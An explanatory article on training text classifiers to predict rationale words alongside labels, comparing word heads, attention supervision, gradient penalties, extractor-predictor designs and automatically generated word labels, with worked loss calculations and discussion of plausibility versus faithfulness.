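# Training text classifiers to predict which words matter: effects on accuracy and on explanation quality

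## What does it mean to train a classifier on the reasons for its decisions?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, websites use them to find hate speech, and a film site might use one to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. To build one, developers usually collect texts already labelled with the correct category, then run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible.

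A label shows that a review is positive, but not which of its several hundred words make it so. Since 2007, researchers have tried to supply this missing information by having someone mark the words that justify the label. The classifier then learns both to predict the label and to pick out the marked words. Picking out the words is an *auxiliary task*, a task that a model learns alongside its main one.

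Large language models can also sort reviews, and can write out a reason on request, but small classifiers are still used because they are faster and cheaper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised models and half a second to five seconds for a large language model, which can also cost 40 to 400 times as much. The gap depends on the hardware, the model and the length of the text.

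### Inside the classifier

A classifier given the sentence "The acting is superb", whose correct label is "positive", outputs a probability for each label, say 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative. It predicts the label with the higher probability.

Many of the classifiers in this research are transformer encoders. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the encoder is the half that processes the input text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others, so the final vector for "acting" also reflects the "superb" that comes after it.

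Attention is the mechanism that does this mixing. For each token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every token *j*, divides by the square root of the vectors' length *d*, and applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one:

*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* )

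The numbers *a*ᵢⱼ are the attention weights. The layer then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the weight from "acting" to "superb" is 0.6, 60% of the new mixture for "acting" comes from the value vector of "superb".

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own parameters. The smaller version of BERT, the encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so even a four-word sentence produces 144 grids of attention weights. BERT also puts a special classification token in front of every text. The final vector of that token serves as a summary of the text, and a small output layer turns it into label probabilities. Another output layer can turn the final vector of each ordinary token into a prediction about that token, so the same encoder can produce both a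 label for the text and a judgement on every word with little extra machinery.

### What an explanation looks like

An explanation, in this field, is usually just a marking on the text. A *rationale* is the set of tokens that a person or a machine marks as the reason for the label. An *attribution* is a score for each token, computed from a trained model, that estimates how much the token contributed to the prediction. With invented numbers:

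| | The | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Rationale | – | – | – | marked |

Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens turns an attribution into a rationale. Human-made rationales are called *gold word labels* when researchers treat them as the correct answer for training or testing.

The scores can be computed in several ways. An attention attribution reuses attention weights the model has already computed, often those of the top layer, averaged over its heads. A gradient attribution uses calculus to find how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. A word-deletion attribution removes words, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability falls. If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.97 to 0.55 without "superb", then "superb" scores 0.42. LIME, a well-known method from Ribeiro, Singh and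 Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), deletes many random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the results.

All of these are estimates, and they can disagree about the same prediction. Attention has drawn much criticism. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, see no compelling reason to use it to find the most important tokens when other methods exist for that purpose. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suggest that the problem is probably that each vector in the upper layers already mixes information from different tokens, so a large weight at the position of "superb" may reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence.

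### Plausible and faithful

*Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider the reason. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the model used to make its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that many authors conflated the two, and argued that this was dangerous.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a film site has a prolific reviewer called Marta Quill, who signs every review. The training texts include hundreds of her reviews, almost all positive, so a classifier can do very well by treating her name as a sign of praise. Given "The acting is superb. Marta Quill", it predicts "positive", and the explanation highlights "superb". Most readers would find that plausible, but it is unfaithful, because the prediction stays positive when "superb" is changed to "dreadful" and changes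 when the name is replaced. Highlighting "Marta Quill" would seem less plausible to readers, but it would be faithful and much more useful to the developer, who would then know to remove the signatures.

This can happen in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either topic. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Even with the message headers removed, the classifier used the names of prolific posters. The explanations looked absurd, which was useful because the fault lay in the classifier and its data.

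People's ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people could already see how the model decided, they wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help users do their work better doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

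Faithfulness is still hard to measure because a model's decision process is not directly observable. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### A better classifier, a better explanation

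People train on rationales hoping for a more accurate classifier, explanations that make more sense, or both. Accuracy was the earlier goal. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) starts from the problem of credit assignment. Many features of a text could be responsible for its label, and an algorithm needs a lot of data to work out which ones are, but a few highlighted phrases should narrow the search.

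They tested this on film reviews. An annotator highlighted the words and phrases that gave reasons to see the film or not to see it, usually eight or nine per review. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had highlighted phrases, accuracy was 91.7%. Highlighting only roughly doubled the time per review for three of four annotators, since anyone who judges a review has to find some reasons anyway.

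That method did not require the classifier to produce a rationale, but the same paper sketched a model that would predict both the label and the annotator's highlights, on the theory that parameters that fit both would generalise better. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) developed this idea into a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight.

Ten years after the first experiment, the concern had shifted to classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recall a hospital model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the records reflected the better care that patients with asthma had received. Ross and colleagues call a model right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well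 and conform to what experts know about the problem. Their method computes gradient attributions during training and penalises large ones on inputs that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Zaidan and colleagues' method instead needed annotators to mark the good evidence.

The clearest demonstration used pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers added a grey patch to a corner of each picture. Its shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The patch is the equivalent of Marta Quill's name. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. Penalizing the network for relying on the patch raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on unaltered digits. The experiments with annotated penalties used images and tables of measurements. On text, the researchers compared gradient attributions with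 LIME and looked for alternative classifiers without any annotation.

Correcting a classifier's explanations should correct its behaviour if, as the paper states, "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior". Without that condition, the explanations can improve while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a developer trains the film-review classifier until its top-layer attention lands on "superb". The lower layers may already have copied information about the signature into the vector for "superb", in which case the classifier highlights the right word but still bases its decision on the name. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) raises this possibility for transformer classifiers in general. It argues that human-looking scores from the attribution method used in training are necessary but not sufficient evidence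 that the classifier relies on the marked words.

Accuracy can also improve without better explanations. The additional training signal may help the model avoid a poor solution whichever words the annotator marked, so a gain in accuracy does not show that the classifier bases its decisions on the annotator's reasons.

### The words people mark and the words the model uses

The phrase "the important words" causes much confusion in this area because it can mean the words that people think matter for the label or the words that a model uses. Either can be the target of the auxiliary task. Human annotators can mark the words they think matter, and an attribution method can estimate which words a trained classifier uses.

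The words people think matter are likely to differ from the words a classifier relies on, even when the classifier works well. In an early experiment, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan's *Thumbs up?* asked two graduate students to list words that would indicate a positive or negative film review. Counting the listed words classified 58% of reviews correctly with one student's list and 64% with the other's, compared with 50% for guessing. A third list of fourteen words, chosen after looking at word frequencies in the data, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of unprompted. Classifiers that learned their own weights for some 16,000 words reached up to 82.9%. They surely did better partly because the lists were so short, but length cannot explain why the third list did better than the students' lists.

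Human rationales also leave out useful evidence. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on everything except those phrases. Annotators also differ in what they highlight. In the same study, the annotator who marked the most phrases averaged about eleven per review, and the one who marked the fewest averaged about five. Only 40% of the first annotator's phrases overlapped with any of the second's. In a few cases, one annotator marked a phrase as a reason for "positive" and another marked part of it as a reason for "negative".

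Agreement with gold word labels measures plausibility. As DeYoung and colleagues note, it does not establish that the model relied on those words. The difference is clearest when the classifier is wrong. A classifier that has seen "acting" mostly in complaints might label "The acting is superb" negative for that reason. A faithful explanation would highlight "acting", but the gold word label is "superb", so the explanation would count as a complete failure in a test of agreement.

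Researchers disagree about whether to train for plausibility at all. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call doing so an ethical issue, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and even when the prediction is wrong. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), Resck, Raimundo and Poco reply that their method trains the classifier on the rationale words, rather than training the explainer to persuade, so the explanations change along with the classifier's decisions. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the explanation methods being faithful. Resck and colleagues concede that no perfectly faithful method is apparent, and take their experiments to suggest that the existing ones are good enough.

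## How is word prediction built into a classifier?

Training a neural classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong and close to zero when they are right. An ordinary classifier has a single classification loss. To add the auxiliary task, researchers usually add an *explanation loss*, which penalises a mismatch between the model's word scores and the target rationale. Ferreira and colleagues give the joint objective in this form:

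total loss = classification loss + *λ* × explanation loss

The *explanation weight*, *λ*, sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the classification loss. Some researchers weight both losses. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, weights the explanation loss by α and the classification loss by 1 − α, so α = 0.6 gives the same balance as *λ* = 1.5. Training requires the rationale, but the finished classifier takes only the text as input.

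Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb" a probability of 0.8 for the correct label. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so here it is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. Suppose also that the annotator marked only "superb", and that the model gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. Binary cross-entropy applies the same formula to every word:

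| | The | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted probability of being marked | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0.511 |

The mean word loss is 0.236. With *λ* = 0.5, the total is 0.223 + 0.5 × 0.236 = 0.341. The training algorithm then calculates how each parameter affects this total and changes all the parameters slightly to reduce it.

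The designs differ in where the word scores come from. This matters for faithfulness because in some designs the scores are not used to choose the label.

### A second output layer

The simplest design keeps the output layer that predicts the label, here called the label head, and adds a word head, which takes the final vector *h*ₜ of each ordinary token and computes

*p*ₜ = σ( *w* · *h*ₜ + *b* )

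Here *w* and *b* are learned parameters, and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) describes a preliminary model of this type for finding the primary site of a cancer from medical reports. The word loss in that model has a weight of 0.25.

A separate sigmoid for each word can leave holes in a phrase. Suppose the probabilities for "well worth seeing" are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, the head marks "well" and "seeing" but not "worth". Pruthi has used a different kind of word head with two groups of co-authors. Both Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, and Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, put a linear-chain conditional random field (CRF)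 on top of BERT's token vectors. A CRF scores a whole sequence of marks at once:

*p*(marks | text) = exp( sum of word scores + sum of transition scores ) / *Z*

The word scores measure how well each mark suits its word, the transition scores measure how well neighbouring marks go together, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to one. The three probabilities above become word scores of roughly +0.4, −0.2 and +0.4 for marking the word, and leaving a word unmarked scores 0. If the CRF has learned a bonus of 0.5 for each pair of neighbours with the same mark, marking the whole phrase scores 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, while leaving "worth" unmarked scores only 0.8.

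Neither version of the word head makes the predicted label depend on the marked words, because the two heads share only the encoder. For example, the encoder could store "this word is praise" in the vector for "superb" and "Marta Quill wrote this" in the vector for the classification token. The word head would then use the praise, the label head would use the signature, and both losses would be low. Training on rationales changes the encoder, which may well change what the label head relies on, but the design does not guarantee it.

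Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues seek *evidence*, which they define as information that lets a user quickly check a prediction, and they explicitly distinguish it from an explanation. In a well-known collection of film reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative label because horror films tend to get poorer ratings, but no expert would mark it as a reason for the verdict. Evidence should therefore leave the word out, even though an explanation of a classifier that uses it should include it.

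Their word head also takes the label as an input, so it is more likely to mark "brilliant" in a positive review than in a negative one. At test time, it uses the classifier's predicted label. When they ran it on one mixed review with each label, it marked "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" for "negative" and "an enjoyable movie and a good time" for "positive". That could help someone check a doubtful prediction, but it also means the system can mark words that support a wrong label.

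### Rare marks and split words

Annotators usually mark only a small part of a text. In the hate speech dataset *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), annotators highlighted about 5.5 tokens per hateful or offensive post, while the average post had 23.4 tokens. A word head that never marked anything would be correct on about three-quarters of the tokens in such posts.

The usual remedy is to give errors on marked words more weight. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) multiplies the loss on each marked word by 1 + *w*. With *w* = 2, the loss on "superb" in the worked example triples from 0.511 to 1.532, which raises the mean word loss from 0.236 to 0.492 and the share due to "superb" from 54% to 78%.

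Carton and colleagues had another reason to give marked words extra weight in the loss. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, an ordinary BERT classifier was right 74% of the time when it received only the human-marked text, compared with 68% for the full text. The advantage disappeared when they randomly deleted about 40% of the marked tokens. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. Missing a relevant word therefore seems worse than including an irrelevant one, at least on that dataset. Their best model for MultiRC multiplied the loss on marked words by five, while their best model for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, used no extra weight.

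People mark whole words, but an encoder may split a word into several tokens. "Unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". A common solution, described in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), is to give each token the label of the original word. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) work with rationales stored as stretches of characters, and use the tokenizer's record of where each token begins and ends to find the tokens that each stretch covers.

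Copying a word's label to each of its tokens gives more influence to words that split into many tokens. If an annotator marks "utterly unwatchable" and the second word becomes three tokens, it contributes three of the four marked tokens. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* by merging token scores into word scores before computing the loss. This seems preferable where annotators chose whole words, since the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, not the annotator's reasons.

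### Training the attention weights

A word head adds parameters to the model. Another design uses scores that the model already computes, its attention weights, and trains them to match the rationale. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues take the attention from the classification token to every other token in the last layer and average it over the heads. The target is a distribution that spreads its weight evenly over the marked tokens, with almost nothing on the others. Their explanation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

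KL = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ ln( *r*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ )

Here *r*ᵢ is the target for token *i*, and *a*ᵢ is its attention weight.

Several other measures would do. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compare six of them. The word scores in the worked example happen to sum to one, so they can also serve as attention weights:

| Measure | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or KL divergence | −ln 0.6 | 0.511 |
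| Mean absolute error | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 4 | 0.200 |
| Mean squared error | (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 4 | 0.055 |
| Order loss | "superb" already scores highest | 0 |

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a term that depends only on the target, so they train the model in the same way. Order loss requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. Joshi and colleagues consider it especially useful when some of the marked words aren't important.

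Different loss formulas give losses that differ by a factor of nine for the same attention weights, so a value of *λ* means little without its formula. Mathew and colleagues got their best results with *λ* = 100 and cross-entropy, and Eilertsen and colleagues set theirs to 10 with mean squared error. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) chose 1.0 for BERT in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, summing squared errors over the tokens instead of averaging them. Qureshi and colleagues tried nine values between 0.001 and 10.

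The marks must also be rescaled before they can serve as the target, because attention weights sum to one and the marks generally do not. Stacey and colleagues divide each mark by the number of marked tokens. Mathew and colleagues average the marks of two or three annotators, divide the averages by a number called the temperature, and apply a softmax. Without the temperature, the softmax would turn the marks 0, 0, 0, 1 into 0.175, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.475, so "superb" would stand out only weakly. A temperature of 0.2 would raise the target for "superb" to 0.98.

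Eilertsen and colleagues leave the marks as zeros and ones. If an annotator marks two words, both have a target of 1, but the weights must sum to 1, so they can't both reach it. The loss is lowest when each marked word has a weight of 0.5, but it never reaches zero.

The training method must also handle texts that have no rationale. HateXplain has no highlights for normal posts, so Mathew and colleagues train the attention on those posts to be uniform, while Eilertsen and colleagues omit the explanation loss for them. Uniform attention is a rather odd target, since nobody has claimed that all the words in a normal post matter equally.

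Attention weights have an advantage over a word head because the classifier uses them in its computation. But some of them can't affect the label, so it matters which ones the loss trains. In the last layer of a standard BERT classifier, only the classification token's attention can affect the label, because the label head uses only that token's final vector. The attention of "acting" in that layer, for example, affects only the final vector of "acting", which the label head never receives. *XAI-CLASS* (Hajialigol, Liu and Wang, 2023) computes its word scores from the whole attention grid of the last layer's last head. If its label head is a standard one, most of that grid has no effect on the label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares the classification token's attention with an average over the attention of all tokens. If that average comes from the last layer, it has the same problem.

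*X-MuTeST* uses a different kind of score that it also calls attention. It takes the dot product of each token's vector with the classification token's vector and applies a softmax. These scores do not contribute to the decision unless the label head also uses them to combine the token vectors.

Even the right row of weights is only a small part of the model. Eilertsen and colleagues trained one head in one layer, which left the other 143 of BERT's 144 attention grids unconstrained. Stacey and colleagues trained each head of the last layer in turn to find which ones benefited most, and settled on three of the twelve. They left the others alone so that different heads could keep different roles. Information can also get around a layer's attention, because each transformer layer adds its attention mixture to the vector that came in. Whatever the classification token picked up about Marta Quill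 in lower layers can therefore reach the label head even if its last-layer attention falls entirely on "superb". Ferreira and colleagues found evidence that classifiers bypass the explanation loss in this way.

Stacey and colleagues also tried a stricter version. They added a new attention layer on top of the encoder, trained its weights on the rationales, and gave the label head only the weighted sum of the token vectors. A token with a weight of zero contributes nothing directly, though lower layers may already have copied its information into other tokens' vectors.

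### Training the gradients

A gradient attribution takes account of every layer between a word and the output, so it is harder to satisfy by rearranging the top of the network. Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on inputs that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, argue that this does not suit text, where it is often unrealistic to call a word completely irrelevant, even a very common one. They work from the words that count in favour of a label instead:

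explanation loss = Σᵢ max( 0, −*Z*ᵢ *G*ᵢ )

*Z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is marked and 0 otherwise. *G*ᵢ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the word's vector, summed over the vector's components. If "superb" is marked and its *G* is −0.3, the penalty is 0.3; if its *G* is positive, there is no penalty. Unmarked words are never penalized, so a text without marks contributes only its classification loss. Developers can therefore mix marked and unmarked texts.

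The researchers had no human rationales for their tasks and simulated them from existing annotations. In the first task, a model had to decide whether a sentence mentions an event, and the marked word was the one that names the event, such as "attack". In the second, it had to decide whether a sentence contains the word missing from a query, and the marked word was that answer. Sentences without an event or an answer had no marks. The models were small convolutional networks, an older type than the transformer. All figures are percentages, without saliency learning and then with it:

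| Dataset | Accuracy | Marked words with a positive gradient | Fall in correct detections after deleting the marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 (events) | 74.4 → 76.9 | 61.6 → 99.3 | 32.6 → 40.9 |
| Rich ERE (events) | 83.1 → 84.0 | 51.6 → 99.8 | 15.4 → 19.1 |
| Children's books (names) | 75.5 → 76.5 | 52.3 → 98.2 | 60.4 → 61.8 |
| Children's books (nouns) | 77.3 → 77.7 | 47.8 → 99.1 | 57.4 → 60.4 |

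Accuracy rose on all four datasets, and the gains were statistically significant. Positive gradients also increased greatly, but this mostly confirms that the training worked, since the loss penalises only negative gradients on marked words. The deletion test is more informative because the loss does not train it directly, and the difference there is much smaller, between 1.4 and 8.3 percentage points. The classifiers already depended a good deal on the marked words, and came to depend on them somewhat more.

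Ghaeini and colleagues applied the same penalty to two later stages of the network. On the event datasets, the gradients at the last of these stages changed much less than those at the word vectors. The share of positive gradients there rose from 63.3% to 65.5% on ACE and from 44.4% to 51.8% on ERE. Simulated rationales are easier than human ones because the name of an event is almost enough to show whether a sentence mentions an event, whereas a film review may contain many partial reasons for its verdict.

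This loss ties the marked words to the output only loosely. Any positive gradient on "superb", however tiny, reduces the penalty to zero, and the gradient on "Marta Quill" can be a hundred times larger without any penalty. The sum *G* is also hard to interpret, because it estimates how the output would change if every number in a word's vector rose by the same small amount, which doesn't correspond to any particular change in meaning.

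Joshi and colleagues multiply each gradient by the corresponding number in the word's vector, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking the vector to zero. They then compare every word's score with the rationale, so a high score on an unmarked word can also raise the loss. This fixes the most obvious problem, but a gradient still describes only very small changes to the input, and deleting or replacing a word is a large change.

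Other attribution methods can replace the gradient if the developer has enough computing power. Qureshi and colleagues trained classifiers with LIME and with integrated gradients, which combines gradients from a series of inputs between an all-zero vector and the real text. They limited integrated gradients to 15 steps and LIME to 128 altered copies of each text, because they had to compute a new explanation every time the classifier trained on a marked example.

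### Selecting the words first

All the designs described so far give the label head access to the whole text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, instead used two networks, which later papers call the extractor and the predictor. The extractor processes the full text and decides for each word whether to keep it. The predictor receives only the kept words and predicts the label from them.

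Lei and colleagues trained both networks without any human rationales, on beer reviews with ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. Their objective has no target rationale to match. It charges for the number of words kept and for broken-up selections:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + *λ*₁ × (words kept) + *λ*₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

Keeping only "superb" in "The acting is superb" adds a penalty of *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ to the prediction error. The penalty is 2*λ*₁ + 3*λ*₂ for keeping "acting" and "superb", and 3*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ for keeping "acting is superb". If *λ*₂ is large enough, the whole phrase has a smaller penalty than the two isolated words.

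Training the extractor is awkward because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, and there is no gradient through such a choice. Instead, the extractor gives each possible selection *z* a probability. The training algorithm samples a few selections, computes the cost of each, and estimates the gradient for the extractor's parameters *θ* as the average of

cost × ∂ ln *p*(*z* | text) / ∂*θ*

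Following this gradient downhill makes expensive selections less likely relative to cheap ones.

Annotators had marked which sentences in about a thousand reviews dealt with which aspect. When the extractor kept 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the kept words were in sentences about appearance. An attention model reached 80.6% with about as many words. For palate, the extractor reached 80.2% and the attention model 65.3%.

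Where human rationales exist, they can replace the charge for length. Carton and colleagues use one BERT model as the extractor and another as the predictor, and add a cross-entropy loss between the extractor's choices and the human marks. To get a usable gradient, they let the extractor give each word a score *s* between 0 and 1. The predictor then receives

*s* × (vector of the word) + (1 − *s*) × (vector of BERT's mask token)

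The mask token is the placeholder BERT uses for a hidden word. Training pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, but a word whose score is still in between is only partly excluded. At a score of 0.1, the classifier still receives a tenth of the word's vector.

When the extractor either keeps or drops each word entirely, this design's structure ties the prediction to the selected words more strongly than any other design's. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls this "certification of exclusion", meaning that words the extractor drops cannot contribute to the prediction through the predictor. If the system predicts "positive" from "superb" alone, the predictor did not receive the signature as input.

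But the extractor has seen the whole text, so when the two networks are trained together, it can encode the prediction in its choice of words, as *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows. In an extreme example from Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, the extractor picks a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one, and the predictor only has to learn this code. Similarly, an extractor could keep "The" when Marta Quill signed the review and "is" when she did not. The kept word would determine the prediction, but a reader would learn nothing from it about why the review was positive.

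Training on human rationales penalizes such codes, because annotators rarely mark "The". The extractor can still use subtler codes, such as keeping one word of praise when the signature is present and a different one when it is absent. Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor to work with any subset of the input, so it has no opportunity to learn a code with the extractor.

The design also tends to be unstable, and the extractor often ends up keeping every word or none. Carton and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the predictor on full texts. They also tried giving the predictor every word, tagged as important or unimportant. Their most accurate model on each of three datasets used these tags. But they acknowledge that the tags only weakly guarantee that the predictor uses the important words, because it again has the whole text.

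### Training on the rationale as a text

Resck and colleagues leave word scores out of training altogether. Their classifier processes the full text for the ordinary classification loss. It also processes the rationale as if it were a short text of its own, along with several random selections of words from the same text. The *contrastive* loss compares the results:

contrastive loss = −ln( exp *g*(rationale) / Σⱼ exp *g*(selectionⱼ) )

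Here *g* is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The sum covers the rationale and the random selections. Suppose the rationale, "superb", gets a raw score of 2.0 for "positive", and the random selections "The" and "acting is" get 0.2 and 0.5. The loss is then 0.33. If "acting is" scored 1.9 instead, the loss would be 0.73. Training therefore raises the rationale's score above those of the random selections. Zaidan and colleagues used a similar idea in 2007, when they compared each review with a copy that lacked a highlighted phrase.

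The weights on the classification loss and the contrastive loss add up to one. An optimisation algorithm tries different pairs of weights and returns a set of classifiers, from which the developer picks one that balances accuracy and plausibility. The method works with any classifier that learns by minimising a loss. Resck and colleagues tested it on logistic regression using word statistics and on small versions of BERT.

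The classifier doesn't name any words, so a developer has to run an attribution method such as LIME on it after training. Resck and colleagues report more plausible explanations and a usually small drop in accuracy. The contrastive loss is computed from the classifier's output, so changing some attention weights in one layer is not enough to reduce it.

This training does not force the classifier to base its decision on the rationale when the full text is available. If a random selection contains "Marta Quill", training will lower that selection's score relative to "superb", as the developer wants. But the name can keep a strong influence as long as the rationale scores higher, and the classification loss still rewards the classifier for using the name when it appears in a full review.

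## Where do the word labels come from when nobody has marked them?

Marking words is slow, and most collections of labelled texts have no gold word labels. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals marked the evidence for diagnosis codes in hospital discharge summaries. The budget covered only 150 of the roughly 122,000 summaries in the collection.

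Researchers therefore often generate the labels automatically. What the classifier learns to mark then depends on where the labels come from:

| Source of the labels | A word gets a high score if | Depends on the text's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword extractor | it has many neighbours in the text | no |
| Part-of-speech rule | it is the kind of word annotators often mark | no |
| Question-answering model | the model returns it as evidence for a given label | yes |
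| Large language model | the model lists it as support for a given label | yes |

None of these scores depends on the classifier being trained. A classifier that relies on Marta Quill's signature gets the same targets as one that relies on "superb". The exception is the second training stage of *X-MuTeST*, which takes its targets from word importance measured on the classifier itself.

### Keywords

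Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, generate word labels with TextRank, a keyword extraction algorithm from 2004. TextRank turns a text into a network whose nodes are tokens, and links tokens that occur within four words of each other. It then updates the score *s* of every token repeatedly:

*s*ᵢ = (1 − *d*) + *d* × Σⱼ *s*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ

The sum covers the neighbours of token *i*, *n*ⱼ is the number of neighbours that token *j* has, and *d* is 0.85. The updates stop after ten steps or when the scores converge. A token that recurs next to different words has many neighbours and gets a high score.

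As a simplified example, suppose TextRank links only adjacent words in "The acting is superb". The two middle words have two neighbours each, and the outer words have one. "Acting" and "is" each score 1.30, while "The" and "superb" each score 0.70. Rescaled so that all four sum to one, these scores become 0.325 and 0.175. With the actual window of four words, each word is linked to the other three, so all four score 0.25. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" leaves the scores unchanged in both cases, because TextRank uses neither the label nor the meaning of the words.

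The method, SALOSS, trains the classification token's last-layer attention, averaged over the heads, to match these scores. Its explanation loss is a KL divergence with a very small weight, *λ* = 0.001 or 0.0001. Chrysostomou and Aletras wanted to make the explanations more faithful rather than to imitate human annotators. They hoped that drawing attention to other informative words would do this by counteracting the mixing of information between tokens.

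Classification performance hardly changed, as measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. Averaged over the classes, F1 stayed the same on three of five datasets and fell by 0.01 and 0.02 on the other two.

To test faithfulness, they deleted tokens in order of attribution, 5% of the text at a time, until the prediction changed. If fewer deletions are enough, the attribution has presumably found words that matter to the classifier. These are the percentages of tokens they had to delete when they ranked the tokens by attention:

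| Dataset | Random order | Ordinary classifier | SALOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 66 | 55 | 42 |
| AG News (news topics) | 67 | 43 | 53 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 51 | 25 | 14 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 44 | 40 | 19 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 54 | 43 | 39 |

Attention is the *guided attribution* here, the one that the explanation loss trains directly. It improved on four of the five datasets. The researchers also tested three other attribution methods, which improved on all five, for a total of 19 improvements in 20 comparisons. Two of those three methods do not use attention weights, so the change went beyond the scores that SALOSS trains.

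However, Chrysostomou and Aletras chose *λ* by running the same deletion test on a separate set of texts, which gave SALOSS some advantage. They also report only one random-order figure per dataset. A random-order figure for the SALOSS classifiers would have shown whether they had simply become more fragile, because a more fragile classifier would change its prediction after fewer deletions in any order.

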